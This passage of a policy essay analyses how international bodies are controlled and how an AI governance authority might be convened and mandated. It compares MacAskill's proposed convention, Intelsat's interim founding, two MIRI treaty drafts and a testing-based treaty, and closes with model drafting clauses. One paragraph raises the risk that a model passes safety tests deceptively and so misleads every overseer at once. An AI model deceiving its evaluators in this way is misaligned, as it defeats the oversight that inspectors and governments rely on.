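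In July 2003 the tribunal set the decision aside. It awarded him his pay up to May 2005, less what the agency had already paid him on leaving, and 50,000 euros for moral injury. He had asked for a million euros, which he meant to give to the agency's work in developing countries. He did not ask for his job back, and his successor had been in it for about a year. The ruling protected his income and reputation but left in place the successor the agency's members had chosen under pressure.

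One difficulty with the judgment is that the head of an organization is more than an employee, as *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* points out. Governments might reasonably want to replace a leader who is honest but has lost their trust. The OPCW's founding treaty provided for appointing a Director-General but did not mention dismissal, so the tribunal had to reason from general principles. A drafter can prevent such a dispute by specifying the grounds for removal, a hearing before independent judges, and a required majority that counts abstentions. Bustani would have stayed in office if removal had required the votes of two-thirds of all members.

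### Four reversal rules

The cases can be compared by the rule for stopping or reversing a body.

| Rule | Where it applied | If members disagree | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must agree to stop the body | WTO rulings; treaty rulings of the European Court of Justice | The body continues | Overreach that one satisfied member can protect |
| One member can stop it | Appellate Body seats; for permanent members, the North Korea panel | The body stops | Paralysis, often for the benefit of a member that the body has ruled against or is investigating |
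| A majority can stop it | The OPCW's dismissal of Bustani | The body continues until a majority forms | Domination by whoever can assemble the votes, and officials who avoid offending them |
| Each member may leave | The WHO; the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The body continues without the leaver | Loss of the members whose money or compliance matters most |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events threaten its interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that it needed only the one remaining day. Three years later it tested a nuclear weapon. A longer notice period, and a duty to return equipment and material obtained as a member, would have made leaving harder, although North Korea might have ignored the duty.

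Exit also works as a threat, because an organization that depends heavily on one payer, as the WHO did on the United States, will feel some pressure long before that payer leaves.

Requiring a majority of between two-thirds and three-quarters of all members seems the least bad rule for most purposes. It stops a single satisfied member from protecting an excess and a single aggrieved one from closing the body. The right default also depends on how much harm a gap would do. Members lose little if a body's power to make new rules lapses for some months while they argue. A gap in inspections is worse, because a member can use it to hide things that inspectors may never find.

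Vacancies need a separate rule. Judges could stay until members replace them, but then a government that likes the sitting judges would have a reason to block their successors. A safer rule would set a deadline, after which an outside official picks from a list of candidates that members approved earlier. Walker's draft would have started each selection automatically 180 days before a seat fell vacant, but it still required consensus to appoint a judge, so the United States could have refused every candidate.

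### Telling overreach from capture and paralysis

The signs that a body is exceeding its mandate are new kinds of orders, answers to questions nobody put to it, and reasons that rely more on its purpose than on its listed powers. A captured body, one that serves a particular member or industry, often stays well inside its mandate. The evidence of capture is mostly in what the body fails to do, such as finish an inquiry or inspect a member that others complain about. Capture can also expand a body's activities, if Babb and Buira are right about the US Treasury and the IMF's loan conditions, and the new activities then consistently suit the same member.

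The signs of paralysis are empty seats, expired mandates and a growing backlog of undecided cases. The clearest sign is that members build a substitute, as they did for trade appeals and for monitoring sanctions on North Korea, because governments do not usually build one when they no longer want the work done.

Some signs have more than one plausible explanation. USTR treated the Appellate Body's late rulings as contempt for its limits, while the body's defenders blamed a lack of resources. The delays became routine in 2011, six years before the vacancies began, so the vacancies cannot explain all of them. A body that has gone quiet may be captured or short of money, and its budget and staff list should help show which.

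A charge of overreach also needs support from other members when it comes from one that has just lost a case or come under investigation. The American complaint about the WTO had some support, since members had accepted in their own talks that parts of it were right. In the Security Council, by contrast, thirteen of fifteen members wanted the panel to continue.

Another test is whether the accuser would accept a repair that leaves the body working. The United States turned down a draft that addressed many of its complaints. Russia rejected a text that already made the panel's midterm report confidential, and insisted on an expiry date for the sanctions themselves. In 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed Bustani without sending the charges against him to an independent investigator, though they could have.

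## Convening the negotiations that would found an AI authority

A lasting body's founding treaty sets the controls over it, so the instructions that governments give the treaty's drafters matter a good deal. Governments agreed on three new global bodies for AI in 2025 and 2026, but gave none of them a clear mandate to write such a treaty.

### What the existing bodies may decide

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, created two UN bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appoints the experts for three years from a list that the Secretary-General proposes, with no more than two from the same country or institution. China initiated the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its seat in Shanghai.

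| Body | What it may decide | Limits | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The content of one summary report a year, and of shorter briefs | Reports must be "non-prescriptive"; no military AI | Published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 |
| Global Dialogue | Its two chairs choose the main topics and write a summary | At most two days a year; no negotiation; no military AI | Met in Geneva in July 2026; due in New York in May 2027 |
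| WAICO | Official accounts mention technical standards, compatibility between systems and support for open-source software | The accounts mention no power to bind members or inspect developers | 38 founding members; China has ratified |

The limit on military subjects became stricter during negotiations. A June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) said only that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI, which would hardly have stopped the panel from studying autonomous weapons. A July version also limited the activities of the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, and the Assembly adopted that wording. But the limit is in the preamble, which lawyers normally use to interpret a text's rules, not as a rule in itself.

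The resolution takes one step toward negotiation. The chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that first called for both bodies. During that review, in the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision.

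In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) call the Dialogue a "non-negotiating format" but describe its mandate as turning scattered initiatives into "a coherent governance architecture". They want it to produce a roadmap with six annexes, including a framework for testing the most capable models, that governments could negotiate. This may be sensible, but the resolution asks only for discussion. If governments want a negotiation, they should convene one, because a forum that starts negotiating without having been convened to do so will have no agreed rules on voting or ratification.

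China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. The signatories listed in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, but not the United States. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts the number of founding members at 38 by November. It quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who described WAICO's focus as practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to do so.

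RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists modest functions for WAICO, such as harmonizing technical standards. But its much wider purpose, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), is to promote "global governance on artificial intelligence" for the benefit of all humanity. The International Court of Justice has derived implied powers from purposes this broad.

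Some supporters want WAICO to do much more. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), by the international lawyer Jianyun Huang, proposes an organization that sets binding safety standards for civilian AI and monitors compliance. Huang would begin with a framework convention and add protocols as members agree. Members would extend the mandate openly by ratifying these protocols, but it would be mission creep if officials read the same powers into the purpose clause.

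### MacAskill's convention

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published a more ambitious idea. He thinks AI may speed up technological development as dramatically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, and he calls this period the intelligence explosion. Governments could then face many urgent questions within months or a few years. His plan, which he presents as unfinished work, goes as follows:

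1. Governments define in advance a threshold that marks the start of the explosion, using guidelines such as AI test scores, investment and economic indicators.
2. A panel of leading experts decides whether AI has crossed the threshold.
3. The United States, which has promised this beforehand, pauses frontier AI development for one month.
4. During that month it holds a convention. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggressive acts such as stealing AI models.
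5. The convention drafts a series of treaties.

The treaties would cover limits on AI development, spending on safety, and who may hold the most powerful systems. They would also cover new weapons, resources in space and the oceans, and the rights of AI systems that may be sentient. Some would protect democracy and people's economic power once machines can replace soldiers, police and workers. MacAskill adds a category for problems that nobody has thought of yet.

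The threshold must come before any country is far more powerful than the rest, while threats such as withholding essential equipment still work. It must also come late enough that politicians take the danger seriously and AI systems can help them deliberate. MacAskill argues that declaring a threshold turns a gradual change into an event that governments can prepare for. He expects the United States to be more than a month ahead of its rivals, so it could pause for a month without losing its lead.

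He gives several reasons for putting so many subjects before one convention. Rapid progress would put them on governments' agendas at about the same time. They affect one another, so treaties drafted separately might conflict. A convention with a general mandate could also deal with a problem that appears only once the explosion has begun.

MacAskill answers most of the obvious objections, though some of his answers are better than others.

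| Objection | His answer | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| The League of Nations and the UN proved weak | Western powers are now close allies, and more specific treaties, such as those on ozone and chemical weapons, did better | It is a better argument for specific treaties than for his convention |
| The leading country has no reason to stop | A pause lowers the risk of theft, supply cuts and pre-emptive attack, and leaders may fear the explosion too | Plausible while rivals can still do harm |
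| The treaties would have no force once the United States held all the power | It might comply anyway, or the treaties could move further development to an international project | Weak, unless the project starts before the pause ends |
| The plan suits only an explosion of medium speed | That is the likeliest speed, and the pause could start automatically if things moved faster | Reasonable, though an automatic pause needs agreement well in advance |
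| The leader may be only a few months ahead | He expects a longer lead than the pause, but concedes that the plan might fail here | A real gap |
| Rivals get another month to steal models | They would gain more from taking part | Uncertain, since a country might do both |
| Governments should regulate now | This is the best alternative, but they will know more later, and a planned convention would prompt early work | Partly convincing, since early rules and a later convention are compatible |

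### Who would control it

MacAskill proposes that experts decide when the convention starts and delegates decide what it writes. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen wanted a similar separation for the WHO's emergency powers. But MacAskill leaves open who appoints the experts, and if the American president does, the separation would mean little. The experts could also start the convention too early, or never. The UN's scientific panel has warned that clear evidence may come too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

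As host, the United States would have the most influence over the agenda. Because the convention could draft treaties on any subject, it could not exceed its instructions on subject matter. Nobody could call it a runaway convention, but governments also could not reject a draft on the grounds that it was outside the convention's remit.

Voting is the least developed part of the plan. Other countries would provide "input", but MacAskill expects that for political reasons the United States would still be "calling the shots". He notes that the details are crucial. Chinese or French delegates would then be little more than advisers, and their governments' only real check would be to refuse the finished treaties. At WAICO's founding, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental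 AI cooperation organization* (2026). Governments that had paused their own AI development would probably expect a vote.

MacAskill compares his plan to the founding of the UN and says the United States wrote almost the whole Charter. But the San Francisco conference of 1945 took two months to finish the Charter, even though the great powers had prepared a draft in 1944. The Charter then took effect 120 days after delegates signed it. MacAskill does not explain how governments would ratify his treaties. In the United States a treaty normally needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so the pause would probably end with draft treaties that bound no government.

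One month leaves almost no time for an outside check. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* dates the first consultation on the panel and the Dialogue to 17 January 2025, so governments needed 221 days to agree on terms for two bodies that decide very little. South Africa's Constitutional Court took about four months to examine a draft constitution. MacAskill expects AI systems to speed up deliberation, and he notes that people often write most of a constitution well before the convention that adopts it. Early drafting is probably the only way to meet his deadline, but it gives the important choices to whoever writes those drafts, as happened with Madison's Virginia Plan.

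The deadline also favours the United States, which is ahead. It can resume development when the month runs out, so if it dislikes the drafts it only has to wait. MacAskill suggests that the convention could continue if it needed more time, but he does not say who would decide this.

### One subject or many?

Most of the successful treaties that MacAskill cites deal with one subject. The exception is the 1994 Marrakesh Agreement, which founded the WTO and covered goods, services and intellectual property together, so a country could accept a loss on one in return for a gain on another. The negotiations took more than seven years, so although bundling may make an agreement possible, there is little reason to expect a quick one.

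MacAskill is right that the subjects interact. A limit on energy use, for instance, would also slow AI development. Negotiators can handle this by consulting one another, so one convention doesn't have to draft everything. Because he proposes a series of treaties, governments could ratify the AI limits and refuse the rules on space. But a quarrel over space could still use up much of the month.

A convention with one subject is easier to control than a general one. If its task is to found an AI authority, any government can see that an article on mining the Moon is out of place. Governments can also send delegates who know the field. MacAskill's best argument for a general convention is that a single-subject one cannot write rules for an unforeseen problem. The Annapolis commissioners of 1786 partly solved this problem by recommending a wider convention instead of drafting anything themselves,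 which let their governments decide whether to hold it.

### Intelsat's temporary founding

Another way to move fast is to found a temporary organization and schedule its replacement. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries did this in 1964, when they signed interim agreements that created Intelsat to own and run a global communications satellite system. The United States had a large technical lead and preferred a small group because fewer countries could agree more quickly.

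Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent from other members, so the Americans had to win some European support. For decisions on matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans on their own could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

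In return for these favourable terms, the United States had to convene talks on permanent agreements. The interim agreements required these to keep the principle of a single global system, protect members' investments, admit any member of the International Telecommunication Union, and let every party take part in making policy.

Intelsat's interim committee reported on the options in December 1968, and the first conference opened in February 1969. Governments needed three conferences, a preparatory committee and a working group to agree on a text in May 1971. The text built on a compromise that Japan and Australia had proposed. The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Management passed from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat in a transition that lasted until 1979.

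Founding the organization on temporary terms got the system working quickly. Intelsat launched a satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, before governments had settled the permanent rules. Allies could accept American dominance because they knew they would get another chance to negotiate. When they did, they had several years' experience of the system.

The risk is that the temporary arrangement determines the permanent one. When the talks opened, COMSAT had managed the system for years, and the interim committee had written the report on the alternatives. Some temporary arrangements also last far longer than intended. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in 1995.

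The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat, but it still needed other countries to host ground stations and wanted their goodwill in the Cold War. The leading AI country might no longer need its partners after a few years under an interim agreement. Intelsat's talks and ratification also took four years. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency rises sixfold each year. If that continued, a fixed compute limit would loosen by a factor of about 1,300 in four years.

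Intelsat also offered its members satellite service and a return on their investment. A body that restricts AI development has less to offer, and Forethought acknowledges that the military stakes are higher for advanced AI than they were for communications satellites. An interim AI agreement therefore needs a much earlier renegotiation date than Intelsat's, and a rule that leaves the leading country worse off if it delays.

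### A model convening resolution

The UN General Assembly could call a conference, perhaps at its 2027 review, by adopting the resolution below. A smaller group of governments could also adopt the same text. The proposed wording is in italics, followed by the reason for it.

1. *The conference shall draft one treaty that founds an authority to set and check limits on the development of the most capable AI models.* With a single task, governments can tell when the drafters have left it. The word "draft" makes clear that the conference cannot enact anything.

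2. *The limits may apply to models trained for any purpose. The treaty shall not regulate weapons or military operations.* If the treaty exempted military training, a government could escape the limits by moving a project to its defence ministry. The exclusion of weapons is in a numbered clause because a preamble is a weak place for a limit.

3. *The conference may name other subjects that need a treaty, but shall not draft text on them.* This allows for the problems that MacAskill expects nobody to foresee, and leaves governments to decide what to do about them.

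4. *A preparatory committee, open to all participating states, starts work at once. It publishes every draft it receives, and no draft has priority until the conference votes.* Most of the work has to happen before the conference opens. Publishing every draft makes it harder for one government to arrive with the only complete text.

5. *The conference opens on a fixed date, or fourteen days after a panel of experts finds that AI has crossed the agreed threshold, if that is sooner. The participating states elect the panel.* The fixed date is there in case the experts never agree. The UN's scientific panel could do this job only if the Assembly gave it more to do than write reports.

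6. *The conference sits for 60 days. Two-thirds of the participating states may extend this once, by 30 days. It may meet again only to correct faults found under clause 10.* Sixty days is about what the San Francisco conference needed with a draft already prepared. The last sentence stops the conference from turning itself into a permanent body.

7. *Participating states suspend frontier AI development, under inspection, until the judges have ruled under clause 10.* Otherwise the leading country would gain from every day of delay. The suspension could last three months or more, which is much harder to accept than MacAskill's one. If governments refuse, they should shorten the conference and leave more to the preparatory committee, but keep the judges.

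8. *Each state has one vote. Adopting the draft requires two-thirds of all participating states, including a majority of those where frontier developers are based and a majority of the others.* Neither group could then write the treaty alone. Counting all participants, as the OPCW did not when it dismissed Bustani, prevents a minority from adopting a text while the rest abstain.

9. *The conference shall not give orders to any government, company or international organization.* A similar ban held in Chile, whereas Venezuela had no effective one in 1999.

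10. *Seven judges, whom the participating states elect before the conference opens, have 30 days to decide whether the draft complies with clauses 1 to 3 and 11. If it does not, the conference has 15 days to correct it.* South Africa's court had a similar task. These judges would check only whether the drafters had kept to their instructions, not whether the treaty was wise, so a month should be enough.

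11. *The treaty takes effect when twenty states have ratified it, including the two with the most AI computing capacity. It binds only states that have ratified it. The conference may not change this clause.* The last sentence forbids what the Philadelphia delegates did. The condition gives two states a veto, at present probably the United States and China, but limits on development would achieve little without them.

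12. *States may apply the treaty provisionally for up to two years. A second conference then reviews it, using a report by experts who do not work for the authority. If the states agree on nothing, the authority's power to make new rules lapses, and its inspections continue.* Provisional application lets limits start before every parliament has voted. Intelsat's interim committee wrote the report on its own future, and outside experts would have less reason to favour the existing arrangement. A leading country that was content with the interim terms would lose the rules that bind its rivals if it blocked the review, while the inspectors would stay.

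13. *Governments publish their delegates' instructions, and the conference publishes its current draft every week.* The state legislatures of 1787 could not react to a draft they had never seen. Delegates may still bargain in private, but their governments would learn of a change of direction within a week, while they could still send new instructions.

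## Drafting the mandate of an AI authority

A conference can follow its instructions exactly and still write a mandate that the new body stretches within a few years. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new bodies to govern AI and left two questions open: how members should vote, and how a body should update its mandate as the technology changes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has since published two complete treaty drafts. Both include rules for voting and for updating the mandate, but the rules differ between the drafts.

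### One institute, two drafts

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would found an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member state has a vote. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reworks the text into an agreement led by the United States and China. The table lists them as the agency draft and the coalition draft. Both forbid states to develop superintelligence, defined as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

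| Subject | Agency draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governing bodies | A yearly conference of all members, a fifteen-member council and a secretariat | A council of the United States and China, which may admit others, and a technical body |
| Banned training | Above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^23 for further training of older models | The same |
| Supervised training, from 10^22 FLOP | Governments report it; no answer within 30 days means approval, but the agency may extend the time | An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve in writing |
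| Thirty-day changes to the limits, after they run out | A majority of the council members who vote | Every council member |
| Inspection of a suspected site | A majority of the council | Every council member |
| Appointment and recall of the Director-General | Two-thirds of the council | Every council member |
| Amendment | All member states; if the council recommends the change, 90 days' silence counts as consent | The council alone |
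| Leaving | Twelve months' notice, and surrender or disabling of the state's large AI chip clusters | The same |

The ban starts below the amount of computation developers were already using to train models in 2024, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. Existing models would stay in use. Both drafts also give states 120 days to move their AI chips into monitored facilities, exempting clusters with no more computing capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

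The drafts differ most on amendment. Scher and colleagues say major revisions need substantial support from the parties, but their draft article requires only the council's consensus. Two governments could therefore change the treaty's purpose and voting rules for every other member. The rule is meant to speed up amendment by requiring fewer signatures, but it also means that a state cannot know what it has agreed to when it joins.

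### Thirty days, and then another thirty

Both drafts let the Director-General immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster size that requires monitoring, and the boundary of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days and then needs the council's approval. In the agency draft, if the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can be enough. In the coalition draft, the United States and China must both agree.

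Neither draft bars the Director-General from reissuing a change that has lapsed. The only condition is that inaction poses a security risk, and that risk will usually still exist 30 days later. The Director-General could therefore keep a rejected limit in force by announcing it again every month, much as the WHO has kept extending its polio recommendations.

The members could respond by dismissing the official, but both drafts make this difficult. In the agency draft, recalling the Director-General takes ten of the fifteen council members, so nine could reject a change every month and still be unable to remove him or her. In the coalition draft, recall requires both governments, so the one that likes the change can protect the official who makes it. The coalition draft also gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, which might let the other government cancel a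 reissued order on the day it appears. But the same article sets a thirty-day period for emergency changes, and the draft doesn't specify which rule prevails.

### Clauses that invite growth

Both drafts define "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk of superintelligence, including early steps towards it. Both also allow the body's own activities to elaborate and modify the term's scope. The council can order an inspection on credible information about such activities, and once it has found a violation, it can act to prevent them, for example by requiring a state to give up AI hardware. The body could therefore expand its own powers of inspection and punishment by widening the definition. The drafters could avoid this by ending the definition with the list of articles it refers to.

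The presumption about unauthorized training is more dangerous. Under both drafts, a developer that exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Another article allows any member to take "Protective Actions" against such a project, as a last resort and in proportion to the threat. These can include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, and the council reviews them only afterwards. The article also covers states that never joined. The drafters included the presumption because a developer could always claim some other aim, but the text provides no way to rebut it, and the Director-General can lower the limit overnight. A training run that was lawful one day could therefore count as a superintelligence project the next, and a foreign government could cite that to justify bombing the data centre.

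Unlike the agency draft, the coalition draft includes a list of approved techniques, and any supervised training run may use only those. A new method is unlawful until the technical body adds it to the list, which reverses the usual presumption. The rule would cover inventions that no drafter foresaw. It would also let the body block a method by doing nothing, and officials who fear blame for approving a dangerous technique have little reason to approve harmless ones quickly.

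The limits on research can change the most. Both drafts divide restricted research into a controlled kind, which governments must monitor, and a banned kind, which nobody may fund, publish or teach. A research division can change these categories and the line between them. The agency draft initially restricts every improvement to the methods behind leading models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The coalition draft restricts only research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it encourages work on particular applications such as drug discovery.

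The coalition draft is inconsistent about whether the technical body may move this boundary. The research article and the clause on thirty-day changes allow it. But the general list of articles whose definitions the body may change leaves out the research article, and so does the amendment article. The omission may be a mistake, but a government challenging a wider ban would cite it.

Moving the line changes how many people the authority supervises. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, the main conferences draw about 70,000 people, and the most important hardware companies employ about a million. The drafts provide for interviewing researchers and monitoring where they work, and the agency draft adds monitoring of their "whereabouts". Governments would have to punish banned research. A researcher could ask the division to clarify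 its rules but could not appeal to a court.

### The conditional treaty of 2025

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that gives most of these decisions to national bodies. They build on the AI safety institutes that the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and others have set up to test advanced models. The treaty would work as follows:

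1. The institutes set a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it.
2. Institutes or other public bodies test models above the threshold while developers are still building them, with access to the models' internal workings.
3. Accredited private auditors check the developers' security and management of risk.
4. If the institutes conclude that a model poses an unacceptable risk, governments make sure that its development pauses.

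The treaty needs no central authority, except perhaps one to carry out inspections, which Scholefield and colleagues think might reduce suspicion between states. There would therefore be no central official who could redefine the scope of the rules. Each institute would also answer to a government that can replace its leaders and cut its budget.

Each institute would judge its own country's companies, which is a weakness. Security rules may prevent foreign institutes from examining a model closely, so they would often have to accept the home institute's results. In early 2025 China had no official institute, though researchers counted five organizations that together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues give a network of institutes the power to pause, but they do not explain how the network decides when its members disagree.

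The phrase "unacceptable risk" also leaves the institutes considerable discretion. The British institute has warned that tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, adds that a model that cannot do the dangerous tasks in a test is probably safe, while one that can do them may still be harmless. An institute that had to justify a pause would therefore often have inconclusive evidence, and its government would also hear from the developer.

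### Objections

Some critics fear that bodies like the ones in the MIRI drafts would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring of researchers and data centres, but argue that the present course is worse, because control over a superintelligence might rest with one to ten people. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Its power to restrict publication is legally uncertain. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

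Their reply is a good argument for having some agreement, but it does not justify every clause. A treaty could prevent the concentration of power they fear without letting the enforcing body define banned research. The coalition draft would also concentrate power itself, because developers everywhere would have to show their code and training data to a technical body that must pass everything it receives to the United States and China.

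Other critics think such bodies would be too weak. Scher and colleagues concede that no political will for their agreement exists yet, and that a secret state project or a country outside the agreement could defeat it. Their agreement would also let existing chips survive, so a government that broke it openly could start training quickly. Neither draft excludes an accused state from the vote on its own case, and in the coalition draft the United States or China could refuse to find itself in breach. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and have means of enforcement. The MIRI drafts use trade by normally barring members from selling AI chips to states outside the agreement, but this would put much more pressure on a small country than on China, which is building its own chip industry.

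The third objection concerns competence. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost applies six criteria, such as accountability and the ability to correct errors, to an imagined superintelligence that governs people within set limits, and finds structural failures on four. Several checks that normally work independently fail together, because each depends on people being able to understand what the ruler is doing.

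An AI authority would differ in that people would be overseeing AI systems, but the warning about shared dependence still applies. The authority's inspectors, judges and member governments would probably all rely on the same tests of a model. If a model could pass them deceptively, all of these people would be wrong at once. The objection is therefore serious for the conditional treaty, which relies on testing. It matters less for the MIRI drafts, because an inspector can count chips and computing time without understanding the model. It would matter again if the authority began to use advanced AI for its inspections.

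### A voluntary framework in the United States

The United States is a recent case of domestic drift. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security. It also calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to thirty days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement.

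*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes what followed the order as licensing in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute in New York, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted.

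The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), which calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026). In October Conner was still asking which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

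The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI came before the framework was complete, so they cannot have been applications of it. The order also disclaimed licensing only under the framework, whereas the Commerce Department acted under export law. It is therefore hard to show that anyone exceeded a legal power. But to a company that could not release its model, it would have mattered little which law the government used. A drafter who wants to rule out licensing should forbid it under any law, and should require the body to publish its rules, since nobody can judge whether an unpublished mandate has been exceeded.

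### Testing the designs

Drafters can test each design against three events: a new training method makes the limits obsolete, the authority extends its reach from training to research, and one member blocks every renewal.

Suppose the new method lets a developer reach the same ability with a hundredth of the compute. Ordinary progress would take about two and a half years to do this at the sixfold yearly gain estimated earlier. The largest cluster that the MIRI drafts leave unmonitored, sixteen H100s, needs about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP. With the new method, it could train an equally capable model in about a week.

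Both drafts let the Director-General lower the thresholds the same day, which is their best feature. But to restore the old margin, the authority would also have to cut the size limit for unmonitored clusters a hundredfold, to about a sixth of one H100. Monitoring would then cover some high-end gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. In the coalition draft, the new limits would also lapse after thirty days if the government whose companies owned the method withheld consent. The list of approved techniques would help only above 10^22 FLOP, and the dangerous runs could now take place just below that.

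In the conditional treaty, the institutes could lower the threshold without a government vote. But if the American institute and its Chinese counterpart chose different thresholds, developers in one country could keep working under the looser threshold.

The MIRI drafts regulate research from the start, so they cannot unexpectedly fail the test on research. Scher and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that AI abilities grow through better algorithms as well as more compute, so a limit on compute alone only slows that growth. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three a year, and note that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of about seven. Anyone proposing a narrower mandate has to answer this argument.

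Neither draft sets an outer limit on the mandate. Suppose a hospital laboratory finds a way to train a diagnostic model on far less data. The agency draft would probably restrict this work if leading developers could use the method too. The coalition draft protects research on medical applications, but not research that greatly reduces the compute needed for general systems, so the division would have to choose between two clauses. A wider ban needs a formal amendment only if it changes the article's purpose, and the division would be the first, and possibly the final, judge of that purpose. The conditional treaty does much better because it gives the institutes no power over research.

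In the agency draft's council, a single member cannot block a renewal but can block an amendment by refusing within the 90 days. In the coalition draft, either government can block everything. The basic ban would continue, since the treaty has no end date, but nobody could adjust it for long, and it would loosen every year. The two governments also provide the whole budget and must agree on each Director-General, so either could close the technical body as the United States closed the WTO's Appellate Body. The conditional treaty has no renewals to block, but a government can decline to enforce a pause at home. If the American or Chinese government did so, little of the treaty would be left.

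### A bounded mandate

The mandate below has six parts. Its figures are placeholders, like MIRI's. Members who share MIRI's view of the danger could lower the threshold or impose an outright ban and keep the rest.

Purpose: *The authority's only purpose is to prevent the training of general-purpose AI models that could cause mass deaths or that people could not shut down. This purpose does not by itself create any power.*

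The second sentence guards against implied powers. It tells judges to begin with the list of powers, as Judge Hackworth wanted in 1949.

Powers: *The authority may require governments to report training runs above 10^23 FLOP, and may refuse permission for runs above 10^25. It may inspect computing facilities larger than sixteen H100-equivalents. It may test models from reported runs and stop the further training of any that prove dangerous, whatever compute they used. It may lower a threshold by up to a factor of ten in any twelve months, if ten members of a fifteen-member council agree, including at least one of the two states with the most AI computing capacity. It may never raise a threshold above the figure in this treaty. A change that would more than double the number of developers covered needs the approval of two-thirds of all members.*

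The two leading states would have permanent seats, and the members would elect the other thirteen. The two states could block a change together but not alone. The council should also approve senior appointments because, in the UN institutions that Heldt and colleagues studied, agency slack had more to do with staffing rules than with wording.

Prohibitions: *The authority shall not restrict research, publication or teaching, monitor individual researchers, enter homes, remove model weights or training data from a developer's premises, or authorize or recommend the use of force. It shall not ask a government to do any of these things for it. A government that restricts a model because of the authority's findings shall publish the restriction and its reasons.*

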